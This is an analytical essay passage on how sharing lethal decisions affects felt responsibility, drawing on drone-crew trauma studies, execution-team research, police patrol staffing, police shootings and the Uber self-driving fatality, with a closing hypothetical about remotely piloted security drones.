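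Changing the rules may have made more difference than the number of people watching. In July 2009 McChrystal restricted airstrikes that were likely to hit civilians and began pressing his commanders about every civilian death. Over the next year, civilian casualties attributed to American and allied forces fell by 28%, and civilian deaths from airstrikes fell by more than 33%. The fighting changed in other ways too, so the rules may not explain the whole fall. Still, the fall is what one would expect if it matters who is held accountable for a death, even when the same number of people take part in the decision.

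### Guilt and trauma among drone crews

Drone crews' accounts seem at first to contradict the idea that sharing a decision makes people feel less culpable. Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator, has described guiding a missile towards a house in Afghanistan and seeing what looked like a child run round the corner just before it hit. He and the pilot asked whether it had been a child, and someone they had never met typed back that it was a dog. Bryant did not believe it, and the strike troubled him for years, although he had neither chosen the target nor released the missile. The Air Force has not confirmed his account.

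Surveys suggest that serious trauma affects a minority of drone operators. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues found that 4.3% met the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, below the 10–18% they cited for military personnel returning from deployment. Devitt's 2022 review of moral responsibility in military teams that combine people with AI cites a later Air Force study with a figure of 6.15% for drone pilots. The two studies may have covered different mixes of people, so the figures don't show that the problem was growing.

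Studies comparing drone crews with other pilots have reached different results. Devitt cites research that found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in pilots of crewed aircraft. But in 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 other Air Force pilots. They found no clear difference after adjusting for factors such as age and experience. Pilots may avoid seeking help because a diagnosis can ground them, which would lower the figures in medical records more than those in anonymous surveys.

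Like other measures of distress, these rates don't show whose decision an operator thought it was. The 4.3% also combines people in different roles, so it can't show whether pilots who release missiles suffer more than the people who point the cameras. If 4% of operators are traumatised, the rest might feel fully responsible and at peace with it, or hardly responsible at all.

Bryant's distress came only after the strike, so it could not have restrained him. He might have been willing to fire because others had approved the target, and then taken no comfort in their approval afterward.

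So the evidence of suffering contradicts the strongest form of Bandura's claim, that nobody in a group feels personally responsible. People in a team may still feel less responsible than they would alone, but testing this would require a comparison with people who decide alone. *Moralities of Drone Violence* (Enemark, 2023) notes that one person generally operates a small armed drone at short range, so researchers could compare these operators with Reaper crews. However, operators near a front line also face danger, which might affect their feelings more than working alone does.

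Devitt treats moral disengagement and moral injury as opposite failures. A disengaged operator feels too little responsibility, and a morally injured one may take on more than is reasonable for one person in a large system. She also discusses the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest a machine takes the blame for failures that others helped to cause. An operator who knew this was happening would feel a sense of unfairness on top of any guilt.

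One of her suggestions is that AI could divide disturbing footage among the members of a team, so that together they see everything but no one person sees too much. This might protect their health. But if operators are careful partly because they dread what they will see, dividing up the footage could also make them more willing to fire. A safer version would limit what operators have to watch after a strike, when it can no longer affect the decision, and leave what they see beforehand unchanged.

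*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews research relevant to people who supervise swarms of drones, mainly in disaster response. Longo argues that physical distance does not reliably protect operators from moral distress. They can see people in intimate detail without being able to help them, and they may feel remorse even when they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. If so, an organisation can't control how guilty its operators feel just by recording whose decision it is. This plausibly applies to armed teams too, but the review doesn't establish that it does, because it contains no new data on operators and a rescuer who fails to save someone is in a different position from a pilot who kills.

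Devitt also proposes questions that could fill the gap in the surveys. She would ask operators when during a decision they felt responsible, when they did not, and what made the difference. If an air force put these questions to the pilot, the sensor operator, the analysts and the commander after the same strike, it could see whether the responsibility they feel adds up to more than one person's or whether each believes it belongs to somebody else. It should also ask these questions when the crew has called off a strike.

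### Execution teams

Prisons that carry out executions divide the work deliberately, partly to spare the staff. One officer may strap down a prisoner's left leg and another his right arm. When Utah executed Ronnie Lee Gardner by firing squad in 2010, one of the five rifles held a blank, so that each shooter could think he might not have killed Gardner. South Carolina, which began using a firing squad in 2025, loads all three rifles with live rounds.

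For *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo questioned 246 people at maximum-security prisons in three southern states. Some carried out executions, some supported the families of the victims and the condemned, and others were guards with no part in executions. The executioners were the most likely to disclaim personal responsibility, dehumanise the prisoners and justify the death penalty on moral and economic grounds. The support staff tended to reject such views, and more strongly than the uninvolved guards did.

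This study probably comes closest to testing Bandura's theory directly on people who really kill in teams, and the result is what he predicted. But it can't show that dividing the work caused the executioners' attitudes. People who already supported executions may have been more willing to join the team, or they may have adopted these views to live with what they had done. The executioners also differed from the others on several kinds of moral disengagement, and the study included no lone executioners, who might have justified the death penalty just as firmly.

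Execution staff also have little to decide, because a jury and several courts have already determined that the prisoner should die. An officer who felt more responsible could do little except refuse to take part. A drone crew, by contrast, has to judge whether a man is dangerous. If dividing the work makes an executioner feel that the decision belongs to someone else, he is largely right, but the same feeling may lead a drone crew's video analyst to stop checking for children.

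### Police partners

Police patrols allow a comparison between people working alone and in pairs, though nearly all the evidence concerns officers at the scene. In *Patrol Staffing in San Diego* (1977), John Boydstun, Michael Sherry and Nicholas Moelter compared 22 one-officer patrol cars with 22 two-officer cars. The officers who patrolled alone faced resistance to arrest less often and received fewer complaints from the public.

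Perhaps a partner makes officers bolder, or perhaps officers who are alone talk more because they can't rely on winning a fight. Neither explanation requires anyone to feel less guilty. Sagan's point that protected people take greater risks fits the results at least as well as Bandura's theory. A remote operator is already safe, so a second operator would not make him bolder in this way. The study also measured trouble in general rather than wrongful shootings, which are too rare to learn much about from 44 patrol cars.

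Devitt describes a case in which removing a partner may have led to a death. Uber originally put two people in each experimental self-driving car, a driver and a partner who looked out for hazards and discussed them with the driver. In 2017 the company cut this to one. The next year, in Arizona, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The test driver, who was alone in the car, was looking at her phone. Devitt thinks a companion might have kept the driver alert. One death can't prove this, but the test driver's job, with its long hours of watching a machine that rarely fails, is closer to a remote operator's work than a police patrol is.

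When several officers shoot at once, people often suspect that one shot set off the others. Four New York officers fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo in 1999 after mistaking his wallet for a gun. If officers fire because a colleague has fired, one officer's mistake could lead the whole group to shoot. In *Contagious Fire?* (2012), Michael White and David Klinger looked for this pattern in Philadelphia police records and found little support for it. But it is hard to tell from such records whether an officer who fired a moment after a colleague was reacting to the colleague's shot or to the suspect.

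*Officer Risk Factors Associated with Police Shootings* (Greg Ridgeway, 2016) compared officers who fired with colleagues who were present at the same shooting and did not, using 106 incidents in New York that involved 291 officers. Officers with many negative marks in their personnel files were about three times as likely to have fired. More dangerous assignments can't easily explain the difference, because officers were compared only with others at the same incident. Officers with the same number of colleagues around them still behaved very differently, so an agency that arms a robot should consider who is on the team as well as how many people are on it. The comparison can't show whether any of the officers who fired would have held fire if they had been alone.

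Contagion could take a different form among remote operators. Campus Guardian Angel's four pilots each fly their own drone and see their own video. If one fires pepper gel at a figure in a corridor, the others may conclude that he saw a gun, when he may have seen only a phone. They would have only seconds to ask him what he saw, although the noise of a shot would not frighten them as it might frighten officers in a street.
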